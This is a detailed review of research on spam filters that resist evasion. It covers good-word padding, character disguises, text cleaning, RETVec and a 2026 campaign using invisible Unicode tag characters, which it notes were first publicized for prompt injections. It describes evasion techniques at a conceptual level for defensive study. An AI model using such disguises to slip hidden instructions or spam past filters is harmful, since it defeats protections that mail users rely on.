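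They suggest that evenness is too limited a measure because it depends only on the weights, not on the mail. If the toy filter gave "pills", "free", "online" and "order" weights of 0.7 instead of 1.4, it would be just as even, but the message would score 2.8 and disguising one word would get it through. The number of changes a spammer needs depends on the gap between the message's score and the threshold, compared with how much each change reduces the score. Biggio and colleagues mostly compared filters trained by the same method on the same mail, which may have kept the gaps similar. Zhang and colleagues' filters had different training sets, so the gaps could vary more.

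Spreading weight evenly also helps only against a spammer who makes a few large changes. The original toy filter has weights of 3, 2, −1.5 and −1.2, while a more even one gives each of the four spam words 1.4 and each of ten good words −0.7. In this example, features can take values between 0 and 1, as in filters that record how often a word occurs.

| Filter | Gap for "pills", "free", "online", "order" | Whole words to change | Equal shift of every feature needed |
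|---|---|---|---|
| few strong weights | 2.5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| many even weights | 3.1 | 3 | 0.25 |

If the spammer lowers every spam word by 0.25 and raises every good word by the same amount, the first filter's score falls from 5 to about 3.1, and it still blocks the message. The second filter's score falls from 5.6 to 2.45, and it lets the message through. The second, more even filter is therefore harder to evade with whole-word changes but easier to evade with many small ones.

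In general, a spammer who puts all the effort into one feature needs a change of

gap / largest weight

while a spammer who shifts every feature equally needs a shift of

gap / sum of all weights

with signs ignored in both cases. An owner who expects a few large changes should therefore keep the largest weight small, which favors even weights. An owner who expects many small changes should keep the sum small, which favors a sparse filter, in which most weights are zero. For a filter that records only whether a word is present, small shifts are impossible, and Zhang and colleagues count changed words in their spam tests.

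Counting words still treats them all as equally easy to change. If a mortgage advertisement has to include the word "mortgage", as Graham suspected, a large weight on that word is safer than the same weight on "free". Spreading the weight evenly would move some of it from a word the spammer has to keep to words the spammer can drop.

### Choosing words that are hard to work around

Builders who reduce a filter's vocabulary usually keep the words that most improve its accuracy. Li and Vorobeychik showed that this discards a telltale word's substitutes. It can also make evasion easier, because the spammer has fewer words to hide. A builder with room for only two spam words would keep "pills" and "free", and the spammer would again need to disguise only one.

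Zhang and colleagues instead choose the set of words θ, of a fixed size, that

maximizes G(θ) + λ S(θ)

G is the accuracy on unaltered mail, S is the average number of words a spammer has to change to evade the filter, and λ sets how much S counts. The search starts with no words. In each round it tries adding each remaining word in turn, trains a filter with the resulting set, simulates attacks on it, and keeps the word that gives the highest total. It divides S by the largest value found in that round so that S is on the same scale as accuracy.

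Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for spam after trying three values and allowing at most a 1% loss of detection on unaltered mail. Suppose one candidate gives an accuracy of 98% and takes 4 changes to evade, while another gives 97% and takes 5. The totals are 0.98 + 0.5 · 4/5 = 1.38 and 0.97 + 0.5 · 5/5 = 1.47, so the search picks the second.

The method was tested on TREC 2007 emails with a linear support vector machine. Each of five runs used a sample of 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages, half for training and half for testing. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message and either knew the filter's weights or estimated them from a substitute filter trained on 500 emails.

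At a false positive rate of 1%, the two ways of choosing words caught about the same share of unaltered spam, with no statistically significant difference. Under attack, the security-aware choice always caught significantly more, for vocabularies of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and for both kinds of spammer. But even the spammer with the substitute filter could get past almost every time by changing up to 20 words, if the spammer knew which words the filter used. Spammers have to change more words to evade a filter built this way, which helps only if they are unwilling to do so.

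The search is slow because choosing 100 words out of 500 means testing 45,050 candidate sets, with training and simulated attacks for each, though the owner can do this before the filter goes into service. The search also considered only the 500 words that ordinary feature selection had kept, so some words that would have made evasion harder may already have been removed.

In a second experiment, on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add objects to a file but could not easily remove any without breaking it. The search mostly kept features that were more common in malicious files. Such an attacker can't hide those features but can add ones typical of harmless files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when attackers face this limit, a builder could pick features that are more common in malicious files without simulating attacks.

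### Scoring the parts of a message separately

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) split each message into parts and treat the whole message as spam if any part is spam, which keeps good words from offsetting bad ones. Machine-learning researchers developed this method, called multiple-instance learning, to predict which drug molecules bind to a protein, because a molecule can take several shapes and needs only one that fits.

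The training labels apply to whole messages, so the filter has to learn what makes a part look like spam. Jorgensen and colleagues use a version of logistic regression in which

P(message is legitimate) = Π P(part is legitimate)

They tried four ways of splitting a message:

- Split-half cuts it in the middle, on the theory that spammers usually put good words at the beginning or end.
- Split-term sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, according to how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate training mail.
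- Split-projection makes two versions of the message, one that keeps what it has in common with typical spam and one that keeps what it has in common with typical legitimate mail.
- Split-subtraction also makes two versions, by subtracting the average spam message from it and then the average legitimate message.

Split-term divides the padded toy message into one part containing "pills" and "free", with a score of 5, and another containing "meeting" and "attached", with a score of −2.7. If the scores are log odds of spam, the parts have probabilities of 0.0067 and 0.937 of being legitimate. The product is 0.0063, which gives odds of about 158 to 1 that the message is spam, compared with 10 to 1 from the ordinary filter. Adding more good words could lower split-term's odds only to 148 to 1, the odds for the spam-like part alone.

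The rule applies equally to legitimate mail, so the rest of the pharmacist's message can't offset "free pills", however much it looks like ordinary correspondence.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested the idea on 36,674 emails from TREC 2006, an earlier collection in the same series. They sorted the mail by date, divided it into eleven blocks, trained on each block and tested on the next. The filters used a vocabulary of 500 words. The attack drew up to 500 good words at random from a list of 1,000 and added them to half of the spam. Only about a tenth of the added words were in the filters' vocabulary, but they still seriously weakened the filters.

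| Filter | Spam caught, nothing added | Spam caught, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |

A filter that caught all the plain spam and none of the padded spam would score 50%, so the ordinary filters missed nearly all of the padded messages. Split-term caught most of them. The other splits helped much less, which suggests that the benefit comes from separating good words from bad ones rather than from splitting itself.

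These figures are for a fixed precision of 90%, so one in ten blocked messages was legitimate. If half of all mail is spam, the false positive rate for logistic regression is about 11% before the attack and 6% after it, so the two columns show the filters at different false positive rates. Performance across all thresholds can be measured as the chance that a filter gives a random spam message a higher spam score than a random legitimate one. With no words added, this was 98.1% for logistic regression and 94.6% for split-term. Split-term did better only once the spammer had added about 40 words. With 500 added, it had 93.3% and logistic regression had 70.2%. A provider whose spam contains little padding would therefore be better off with logistic regression.

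Filters that ignored good words altogether missed a lot of spam. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spam-like words only, the attack had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 72.3% of spam. Split-term with only its spam-like part caught at most 75.7%.

Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated a spammer who knew the training mail and the filter's vocabulary and added every good word in that vocabulary to every spam message. Logistic regression then caught 5.7% of the spam. Split-term caught 74.3%, but more than a fifth of what it blocked was legitimate. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

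A spammer can also exploit split-half by choosing where in the message to put the good words. The other splits avoid this because they ignore word order. None of the splits deals with disguised words, which Jorgensen and colleagues left out of their tests. They suggested that a separate program could restore the original spelling before the filter processes the message.

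## Can disguised text be undone before the filter reads it?

A program that undoes disguises before the filter runs, as Jorgensen and colleagues suggested, can work on a copy of the message, so the recipient still gets the original. One rule can cover every word, which makes the approach appealing as a preemptive defense. For example, a rule that deletes invisible characters restores any word a spammer has split with them, including words the filter's owner never thought of.

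Computers store each character as a number assigned by the Unicode standard. The Latin "a" is 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is 1072. Filters work with these numbers, so a spammer can change the characters in a word without changing how it looks to a reader. In the toy filter, each change below stops the filter from recognizing "pills" and lowers the score of the message "pills", "free" from 5 to 2.

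| What the spammer does to "pills" | What brings the score back to 5 |
|---|---|
| puts an invisible character between two letters | deleting characters that have no visible form |
| uses full-width or decorative letters | Unicode normalization |
| uses a Cyrillic letter for the "i" | a table of look-alike letters |
| writes "p1lls" | a look-alike table that includes digits, or spelling repair |
| writes "pilsl" | spelling repair |
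| writes "p i l l s" | joining single letters |
| writes "tablets" | none of these |

Unicode normalization is a standard procedure for characters that have more than one code. It encodes "é" the same way whether the sender typed one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and its broader form also turns full-width and decorative letters into ordinary ones. It does not change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, because they belong to a different alphabet, and it does not delete invisible characters such as the zero-width space, so filter builders need separate rules for both.

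The rules can damage legitimate text. A table that changes every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter scrambles Russian mail, so a careful builder would apply it only to words that mix alphabets. Changing "1" to "l" alters prices and dates. Cleaning can also destroy evidence, such as the difference between "V1agra" and "Viagra" that Graham's filter used. The program can keep that evidence by recording each repair. If the toy filter added 2 points for a repaired word, the disguised message would score 7, more than the plain one.

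### What disguises do to filters for text messages

Salman and colleagues tested spam detectors rather than cleaning programs, but their results give an idea of how large a problem cleaning has to fix. They trained their own filters, ran several that other developers had published, and sent messages to three phone apps. The table gives the share of spam each one caught. DistilBERT and RoBERTa are variants of BERT, and fastText is a simpler method that builds words from fragments.

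| Detector | Unaltered | Spaces inserted | Letters swapped | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 64.7% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 63.2% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| published DistilBERT filter | 97.7% | 65.8% | 77.8% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| published RoBERTa filter | 99.7% | 58.7% | 77.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
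| own fastText filter | 96.9% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| own BERT filter | 99.0% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 41.3% |

All three apps missed more than half of the spam that contained invisible characters or look-alike letters.

Invisible characters hardly affected the DistilBERT filter but ruined the RoBERTa one. This is probably partly because the standard software that prepares text for BERT and DistilBERT deletes such characters, while RoBERTa's keeps them. If so, some of these filters were already cleaning their input, though their builders may not have thought of this as a defense. The difference in software can't be the whole explanation, because two other published BERT filters caught only 55.6% and 65.6% of spam with invisible characters.

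Salman and colleagues instead propose running three different filters and marking a message as spam if any of them does. They combined fastText with an older type of neural network and a BERT filter hardened on two of the attacks. The combination caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alike letters, but it also blocked 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.30% for the original BERT filter alone. A look-alike table might have caught as much spam with fewer false positives, but they did not try one.

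These figures don't carry over directly to email. Text messages are short and have no email headers, and Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card so that the sender's reputation wouldn't affect the results. An email provider can still block a disguised message because of its sender or its links.

### Repairing the spelling

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* tested spelling repair on email. The basic version of its cleaning program lowercased text, removed numbers, special characters and very common words, and replaced links with a standard marker. The full version also corrected words up to two edits away from a known word and split words that had run together, turning "settlment" into "settlement" and "travelagency" into "travel agency".

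The researchers trained five types of classifier on 96,000 legitimate emails from Enron and 24,000 phishing emails, with three ways of turning words into numbers. They then tested all 15 combinations on 22,458 later Enron emails and 4,491 later phishing emails. On the later mail, the F-measure rose with full cleaning in nine combinations and fell in six, which doesn't support the paper's claim that full cleaning consistently did better. The best result was 86.64% with basic cleaning and 84.39% with full cleaning, both from a neural network.

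The precision and recall figures for that network show that full cleaning reduced the share of phishing it missed from 9.9% to 6.9% but raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 5.5%. Spelling repair can apparently make legitimate mail look more like phishing, possibly because it changes names, abbreviations and technical terms into ordinary words.

Spelling repair did much better on mail with deliberate misspellings. The researchers ran four automated attacks on about a tenth of the later phishing emails, then cleaned every email that got past the classifier and classified it again. The table shows how many of these emails the neural network then caught.

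| Attack | After basic cleaning | After full cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 18.2% of 318 | 88.8% of 412 |
| Pruthi | 7.1% of 28 | 52.9% of 51 |
| TextBugger | 41.5% of 277 | 63.0% of 408 |
| the researchers' own, with look-alike letters | 22.1% of 276 | 89.0% of 382 |

Full cleaning worked less well against TextBugger, which altered over half the words in an average email, than against DeepWordBug, which altered less than a fifth. Most of the other classifiers also improved. The exception was a support vector machine, which did better with basic cleaning against two of the attacks.

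The larger totals in the last column show that the network trained on fully cleaned text was easier to fool before the cleaning step, so the protection came from the cleaning and not from a stronger classifier. The attacks targeted only the classifier and were not designed to find misspellings that the spelling program would leave alone or change into a harmless word. The results therefore apply to a spammer who doesn't know about the cleaning.

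The same paper reports that its models were resilient to phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, though such emails contain few misspellings to repair.

### Keeping misspelled words close together

A cleaning program has to decide which word the sender meant. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Google that avoids this decision by giving a word and its misspellings similar lists of numbers. The method is a vectorizer, the part of a text classifier that turns words into such lists. It has no fixed vocabulary, so it can convert any spelling.

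RETVec first writes the Unicode number of each character as 24 binary digits. It uses up to 16 characters per word, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 digits. The letter "i" is 105, or 1101001 in binary, and the digit "1" is 49, or 0110001. These differ in three places, so "pills" and "p1lls" differ in only three of their 384 digits. But inserting a character near the start of a word shifts every later letter by one position and changes many more digits.

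A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters then converts the 384 digits into an embedding of 256 numbers. To train it, Bursztein and colleagues took 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and added 8.88 million random strings. They made 20 copies of each and put typing errors into 16 of them, with at most four errors per copy and no more than a quarter of the characters changed. They used 22 kinds of error, all of them deletions, insertions, substitutions or swaps.

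Each training batch contained two versions of every word in it. The network learned to give them similar embeddings and to keep different words apart, using a standard formula called the multi-similarity loss. For one word, this is

loss = (1/α) log[1 + Σ exp(−α(s − λ))] + (1/β) log[1 + Σ exp(β(s − λ))]

where s measures how similar two embeddings are, with 1 for embeddings that point the same way. The first sum covers other versions of the same word, and the second covers different words. Bursztein and colleagues set α to 4, β to 40 and λ to 0.5. If "pills" and "p1lls" have a similarity of only 0.2, they add 0.37 to the loss, which falls to 0.05 once the similarity reaches 0.9. If "pills" and "meeting" have a similarity of 0.9, they add 0.40, and at 0.2 they add almost nothing.

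The embedding represents a word's spelling, not its meaning, so it doesn't help the classifier treat "tablets" like "pills". It also can't always distinguish a misspelled "pills" from a correct "bills". The rest of the classifier has to do that using the surrounding words.

Bursztein and colleagues tested RETVec on news articles, using a small BERT model that sorts them by topic. They ran three attacks that change individual characters, choosing the changes separately for each version of the model.

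| Vectorizer | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (common word fragments) | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec, binary digits only | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec, full | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

This is a harder test than the one for spelling repair because the attacks targeted the model with the defense in place. RETVec helped considerably, but the attacks still succeeded almost half the time. Nearly all of the improvement came from the binary encoding. The trained embedding mattered more for random typing errors, where it raised accuracy by up to 15% over the binary encoding alone. Deleted letters remained the hardest errors for RETVec.

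### What Google reported for Gmail

In a blog post, Google (2023) reported replacing the vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec. By its own figures, this improved the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, by 83%. Google attributes part of the drop in TPU use to the vectorizer's small size, which allowed the rest of the model to be smaller without losing performance.

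In the paper's test on Google's internal mail, RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the old model would have missed, which is not the same as catching 38% more spam overall. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51%. If that means percentage points, the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That is still a large gain for a service the size of Gmail.

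The test is valuable because it used real mail and, according to Bursztein and colleagues, changed only the vectorizer. But Google did not publish the mail or separate disguised spam from the rest, so outsiders can't check the figures or tell how much of the gain came from undoing disguises. RETVec was also slightly more accurate than other vectorizers on ordinary text.

### Invisible characters in 2026

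Spammers had been using invisible characters for years. Microsoft (2021) listed them among the tricks in phishing emails, along with zero-size text. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a much larger campaign that used an unusual set of them, the Unicode tag characters. Unicode originally included these invisible copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation to mark the language of a text. They became well known when security researchers used them for prompt injections.

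Microsoft had written a rule to detect such hidden instructions. The first version also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters, so Microsoft excluded those. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages Microsoft examined advertised business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding".

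Microsoft reports a weekday peak of 2.37 million messages. The Indian Express (2026) reported a rise to 2.5 million within four days, a figure that does not appear in Microsoft's post. The post also gives inconsistent dates for the peak, as TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and it dropped sharply again after May 15.

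These figures include every message that contained the characters, whether or not it reached an inbox. Microsoft says that defenses that did not depend on spotting the characters flagged over 99% of these messages. These defenses included checks on the sender and links, as well as machine-learning classifiers. If the same share held on February 9, fewer than 13,000 of that day's messages got past those defenses, and the rule for tag characters may have stopped some of those messages. Microsoft does not say how many were delivered.

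TNW's conclusion that the evasion failed is fair for Microsoft's defenses as a whole, but the figures don't show whether the characters fooled the text classifier. To find out, Microsoft would have to compare the classifier's verdicts on the same messages with and without the characters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform the spammers used to send their mail, says it made this comparison with its own checks and got the same verdicts both ways. But the platform still relayed the campaign, so its checks evidently did not stop the plain version of these messages either. The figures also don't show how other email providers fared.

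Microsoft advises defenders to remove invisible characters before looking for suspicious words, and to check that their software covers tag characters as well as the more familiar zero-width spaces. A program that removes only the characters on a list will miss any others, just as a filter trained on known misspellings can miss new ones. Unicode marks the characters that software should normally leave invisible, so developers can remove the whole category, including characters that no spammer has used yet. Microsoft also recommends treating tag characters as a warning sign, since they are rare in legitimate mail except in flag emoji.

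A filter can also take a picture of the message and use character recognition to extract the text a person would see. This removes invisible characters and text in size-zero font without needing a rule for either. But it takes more computing than deleting characters, and spammers can defeat it with noisy pictures, as they did with image spam.

### Changes of wording

None of these methods helps against a spammer who uses plain, correctly spelled words, whether to replace telltale words or to pad the message. When Salman and colleagues replaced words in spam with similar ones, the share of spam caught by the three apps fell from 78.5–89.6% to 68.6–72.5%. Cleaning the text could not have prevented this drop, because the new words were not disguised.

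Cleaning the text can therefore remove many related tricks at once, but spammers can still change the wording or stop disguising it. The campaign Microsoft described began months before the spammers added tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

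## Does a filter hardened once still catch spam sent years later?

Hardening would save a filter's owner the most work if it removed the need for retraining. Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass came close to claiming that it does, in research for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. They reported that a hardened filter trained once, on 2,000 old emails, lost almost no accuracy on mail sent over the next four years, while an ordinary filter got substantially worse.

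### Does spam change in a predictable direction?

A filter's owner can prepare for future spam only if spammers change their messages in some consistent way. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) looked for two signs of this in old mail. They checked whether the change was sensible, with spam becoming more like legitimate mail, and whether it was regular, with spam moving steadily in that direction instead of back and forth.

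The data were about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006, taken from public sources and from a spam trap run by Bruce Guenter. A spam trap is an address that nobody uses for real correspondence, so nearly everything it receives is spam. The size and dates match the mailing-list collection that Brückner and colleagues used, so these are probably the same emails.

The emails contained more than 250,000 different words. Colbaugh and colleagues reduced these to 20 features with singular value decomposition, a standard method that combines words that tend to occur together into weighted sums. If "pills" and "free" nearly always appeared in the same messages, one number could represent both with little loss of information. A naive Bayes filter classified about 97% of a 2,000-message sample correctly with anywhere from 5 to 100,000 features.

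They then grouped the mail from January 2001 to July 2003 by quarter and averaged each feature separately for spam and legitimate mail. For the feature they plotted, the legitimate average hardly changed, while the spam average moved almost steadily toward it. They say the other 19 features behaved similarly.

In a later presentation, *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) extended the check to other kinds of attack. They took the five most "significant" features in each of six datasets, two each of spam, phishing and malware. For 28 of the 30 features, the average among malicious items had moved toward the average among harmless ones.

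Features from the same dataset are not independent, because one change in spammers' habits can move several of them at once. If each case were an independent coin toss, 28 or more out of 30 would move toward harmless activity about once in 2.3 million tries. A more cautious count treats each dataset as a single observation. In all six, most features moved toward harmless activity, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries. That is decent evidence of a tendency, but much weaker than 28 out of 30 suggests. The count also covers only the direction of each change, not its size. If the researchers picked features on which the two classes differed unusually widely at the start, some narrowing would be likely even without adaptation.

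It is unclear from the averages why spam changed. Individual spammers may have reworded their messages to get past filters, or the trap may have begun receiving mail from different spammers. Colbaugh and colleagues allow for both by modeling how a whole "ecology of attackers" changes over time. A filter's owner may not care about the cause as long as the trend continues.

A filter hardened once may not keep catching spam. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the spammers' choice of good words kept reversing. Colbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not settle the question. They cite one study of repeated games in which some strategies led to chaotic behavior, and another, by Colbaugh, in which a wide range of strategies led to predictable behavior.

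### How Algorithm PD works

The hardened filter comes from a procedure called Algorithm PD, for "predictive defense". The owner starts with labeled mail, in which xᵢ is the list of 20 numbers for message i, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1 as before. The owner then solves

min over w, max over a: β‖w‖³ − α‖a‖³ + Σ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + a))

and marks a new message x as spam if w·x is positive.

The filter's 20 weights are w, and the spammer's attack is a, 20 numbers added to a message's features. The loss is the squared difference between a message's label and its score. The spammer picks the a that raises the total loss most, and the filter's owner picks the w that keeps it low. They take turns responding to each other.

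The term β‖w‖³ penalizes large weights, as most filters do. Large changes to a message are penalized by α‖a‖³, because spam that looks exactly like ordinary correspondence can't sell anything. Colbaugh and colleagues set β to 0.1 and α to 0.001. The third power helps because the squared loss grows with the square of the shift a. If the penalty on a grew at the same rate, the spammer's best shift could be infinitely large.

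The game is small because the same a applies to every message. The players choose 40 numbers in total, no matter how many emails the owner has, whereas Brückner and colleagues' simultaneous game grows with the amount of training mail. But because a is the same for every message, Algorithm PD cannot represent spammers who use different tricks for different messages.

The algorithm's "prediction" is the shift that would most damage the current filter, as in the worst-case models that Brückner and Scheffer tested. The formula does not use the dates of messages. The drift from 2001 to 2003 is a reason to believe that spammers try to resemble legitimate senders, but the algorithm does not measure that drift or project it forward.

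### Does the attack shift legitimate mail too?

As printed, the formula adds *a* to every training message, including legitimate ones, which no spammer can change. Colbaugh and colleagues explain the formula inconsistently, since they describe a spammer who alters spam but also describe the filter's training data as the full set of shifted messages.

Colbaugh and Glass (2012) report a separate experiment on filters that switch at random in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, a collection of papers from Sandia. They attacked the finished filters by shifting only the spam, so they evidently think of the attack as a change to spam. But the paper with that experiment prints the same training formula, so their program may have shifted legitimate mail during training.

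A filter with one feature illustrates the difference. Suppose the feature's value is +1 for the average spam message and −1 for the average legitimate message, and the filter's weight is 0.8. The table gives the total loss on these two messages, excluding the penalties.

| Shift | Applied to both messages | Applied to spam only |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 toward legitimate mail | 0.40 | 0.40 |
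| 0.5 away from legitimate mail | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If only the spam moves, the attacker benefits from moving it toward legitimate mail, which fits the drift that Colbaugh and colleagues found. But if both messages move, the two directions are equally good for the attacker, so the model no longer predicts that spam will come to resemble legitimate mail.

If both messages shift by 0.5, the owner's best reply is to reduce the weight from 1 to 0.8, whichever way they move. With a single feature and a threshold of zero, a smaller weight changes no verdicts. With 20 features, smaller weights can change some verdicts by altering the balance between features, but a stronger ordinary penalty on large weights has much the same effect. If the program followed the formula as printed, Algorithm PD may be closer to an ordinary filter with a stronger penalty than to a forecast of spammers' behavior. Colbaugh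 and colleagues could have checked this by running the algorithm with *a* fixed at zero, but they don't report doing so.

### The four-year test

For an earlier method, Colbaugh and Glass had to specify in advance which trick spammers would use. They trained a filter on mail from the Ling-Spam collection, plus artificial spam padded with good words, and tested it on 468 spam messages, half of them padded. It caught 428, compared with 215 for naive Bayes, which missed every padded message. Each filter blocked 2 of 526 legitimate messages. Here too, training on a simulated attack helped against the same kind of attack.

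The four-year test was more demanding because the later spam came from real spammers and the filter had no advance information about their tactics. Colbaugh and colleagues trained Algorithm PD and a well-tuned naive Bayes filter on the 1,000 oldest spam messages and 1,000 oldest legitimate ones. They divided the mail from the next four years into 16 quarters, drew equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages from each, and ran both filters on these samples without retraining.

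They report that Algorithm PD had "almost no degradation" over the four years and that naive Bayes had "a substantial drop". They give quarterly accuracy only as curves. Accuracy also combines missed spam and blocked legitimate mail into one figure. On equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a filter with 95% accuracy could be missing a tenth of the spam and blocking no legitimate mail, or it could be catching all the spam but blocking a tenth of the legitimate mail, which few users would accept.

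The result is striking if it holds, but several features of the test make it hard to credit the model of the spammer.

As in Brückner and colleagues' tests, the spammers were not facing the hardened filter, and some of the filters they did face probably resembled naive Bayes. If so, their changes would have hurt the naive Bayes filter more than one that worked differently, even if that filter was not designed to anticipate attacks. If providers had adopted Algorithm PD in 2000, spammers would have looked for ways around it.

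Keeping the naive Bayes filter unchanged for four years also makes it easier to beat, because such filters normally learn from each message a user reports as spam. The test shows how two filters perform over time without retraining. This matters to an owner who can't retrain often, but few mail providers are in that position.

The filters differed in more than the attack term. Algorithm PD fits a linear filter by least squares, whereas naive Bayes estimates each feature separately. Colbaugh and colleagues do not say clearly whether the naive Bayes filter in this test used the 20 combined features or the original words. Any of these differences might help a filter keep catching spam over time. Brückner and colleagues' tests on later mail are more informative because they compared game-based filters with ordinary filters of the same type.

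Finally, the spam and the legitimate mail came from different places, so a filter could learn to recognize the source instead of the sales pitch. If most of the legitimate messages come from technical mailing lists, the filter may treat software terms and list footers as proof that a message is legitimate. Those signs can stay reliable for years in the archive, because spam sent to a trap address is unlikely to contain them. They would be of little use in an inbox where the legitimate mail is receipts, newsletters and notes from relatives. Both filters had access to these signs, so the signs alone can't explain the difference between the filters. But they could have kept accuracy higher than it would be in a real inbox, especially for a filter that relied on them more.

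Colbaugh and Glass published the same four-year test, with the same settings, in at least three papers, so these count as one piece of evidence. Nobody else appears to have published a replication.

### Projecting the weights forward

Another of Colbaugh and Glass's methods uses changes in the filter over time. If the weights change steadily between filters trained in successive years, the owner can continue the trend and install the filter that next year's mail would probably produce. They trained a separate naive Bayes filter on each quarter's mail, using five combined features, and found that most of the weights changed steadily. For instance, as one feature became less typical of spam, its weight fell.

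For the test, they numbered the quarters from early 2001 and used only the filters from quarters 5 and 9, which are a year apart. The predicted weights were

w(predicted) = 2·w(quarter 9) − w(quarter 5)

This method predicts each weight by adding its change over the past year to its latest value. If the weight of "pills" had fallen from 3.4 to 3.0 over the year, the predicted weight would be 2.6.

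They tested the predicted filter on mail from quarters 13 to 18, ending in mid-2005, and compared it with two other naive Bayes filters. One was the unchanged filter from quarter 9. They trained the other afresh on mail from each test quarter, which gave it an unfair advantage. The predicted filter did significantly better than the unchanged one and about as well as the one trained on the test quarters.

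This is better evidence than the test of Algorithm PD that spam is predictable, even though the method is much simpler. All three filters were naive Bayes filters with the same five features, so the differences in their results came from the weights. The prediction used only older mail. But this is one forecast on one collection, and the unchanged filter was a year old when the test began. The researchers left out quarters 10 to 12 to make the task harder. An owner would normally have that mail and could retrain on it, but the test included no filter retrained on it.

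Extrapolating a trend also works only while the trend lasts. At the same rate, the predicted weight for "pills" would reach zero after several more years and then turn negative, so the filter would treat the word as a sign of legitimate mail. The filter's owner would have to check the forecast against new mail from time to time, restoring some of the work prediction was meant to save.

### Ordinary filters that lasted

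Some filters in Bhuthegowda's thesis also stayed accurate for years without any hardening. Bhuthegowda trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on spam from other years. The spam came from Guenter's trap, which also supplied spam to Colbaugh and Glass. The features were single words, pairs of neighboring words, and the day and hour each message arrived.

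| Year of the training spam | Accuracy on other years |
|---|---|
| 2000 | fell rapidly after 2001, then stayed roughly level |
| 2005 | high throughout |
| 2010 | high throughout |
| 2015 | high throughout |

Only the filter trained on mail from 2000 behaved much like Sandia's naive Bayes filter. The one trained on mail from 2005 still worked on spam sent 11 years later. If that result is reliable, someone running a filter in 2005 would have had little need for one that predicts how spam will change.

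Bhuthegowda offers two explanations for the weak filter. The archive contains far less spam from 2000 than from later years, so the filter had few examples to learn from. Spam may also have changed drastically after 2001. A simple test could separate the two by cutting the 2005 training set to the size of the 2000 set and checking whether that filter also aged badly, but the thesis does not include it.

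Both explanations could apply to the Sandia result. Colbaugh and colleagues trained on only 2,000 messages. If the oldest of these date from 1999, the four-year test ended in 2003 or 2004 and covered the years in which Bhuthegowda's weakest filter failed. Brückner and colleagues found that their game-based filters' advantage shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes might therefore have lost less accuracy over time if trained on more mail, and the gap between the two filters might have been smaller a few years later.

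The thesis has a more serious weakness than the Sandia data does. Its tests on later years used newer spam but the same legitimate mail, all of it from the company Enron. A filter could keep doing well on newer spam by recognizing Enron's correspondence and marking everything else as spam.

The weights suggest that this happened to some extent. Certain hours and days of the week were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail in the filters for March 2000 and March 2015, probably because of when Enron's staff wrote email and when the trap happened to receive spam. Ordinary business words were also strong signs. A filter that relies on such features will catch spam from 2016 without having learned anything lasting about spam, and it would probably block a lot of legitimate mail from any other organization.

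Other weights did change with the spam. "Viagra", "free" and "money" were among the strongest signs of spam in June 2000 and June 2001 but lost importance later. By June 2015 and June 2016, the strongest signs included a character encoding for Japanese text and "ru", probably from links to Russian websites. The later filters remained accurate even though the vocabulary had changed a great deal, perhaps because they had enough other clues or because they only distinguished Enron's email from everything else.

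A filter trained on a sample from every year did better than any filter trained on a single year. In one version, Bhuthegowda took a quarter of each year's mail, which left few examples from the early years, and accuracy on mail from 2000 to 2002 fell slightly. This suggests that the filter trained on 2000 did poorly partly because it had too few examples. It also suggests keeping old spam in the training data, since a filter needs examples of old tricks to recognize them if spammers use them again.

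### Tricks that start and stop abruptly

Spam often changes more abruptly than the averages that Colbaugh and colleagues studied suggest. Spammers turned to image spam in 2006 and later largely gave it up. The 2026 campaign with invisible tag characters took off in a single day and had mostly subsided by late March. A forecast based on the previous year's trend would not have included either trick.

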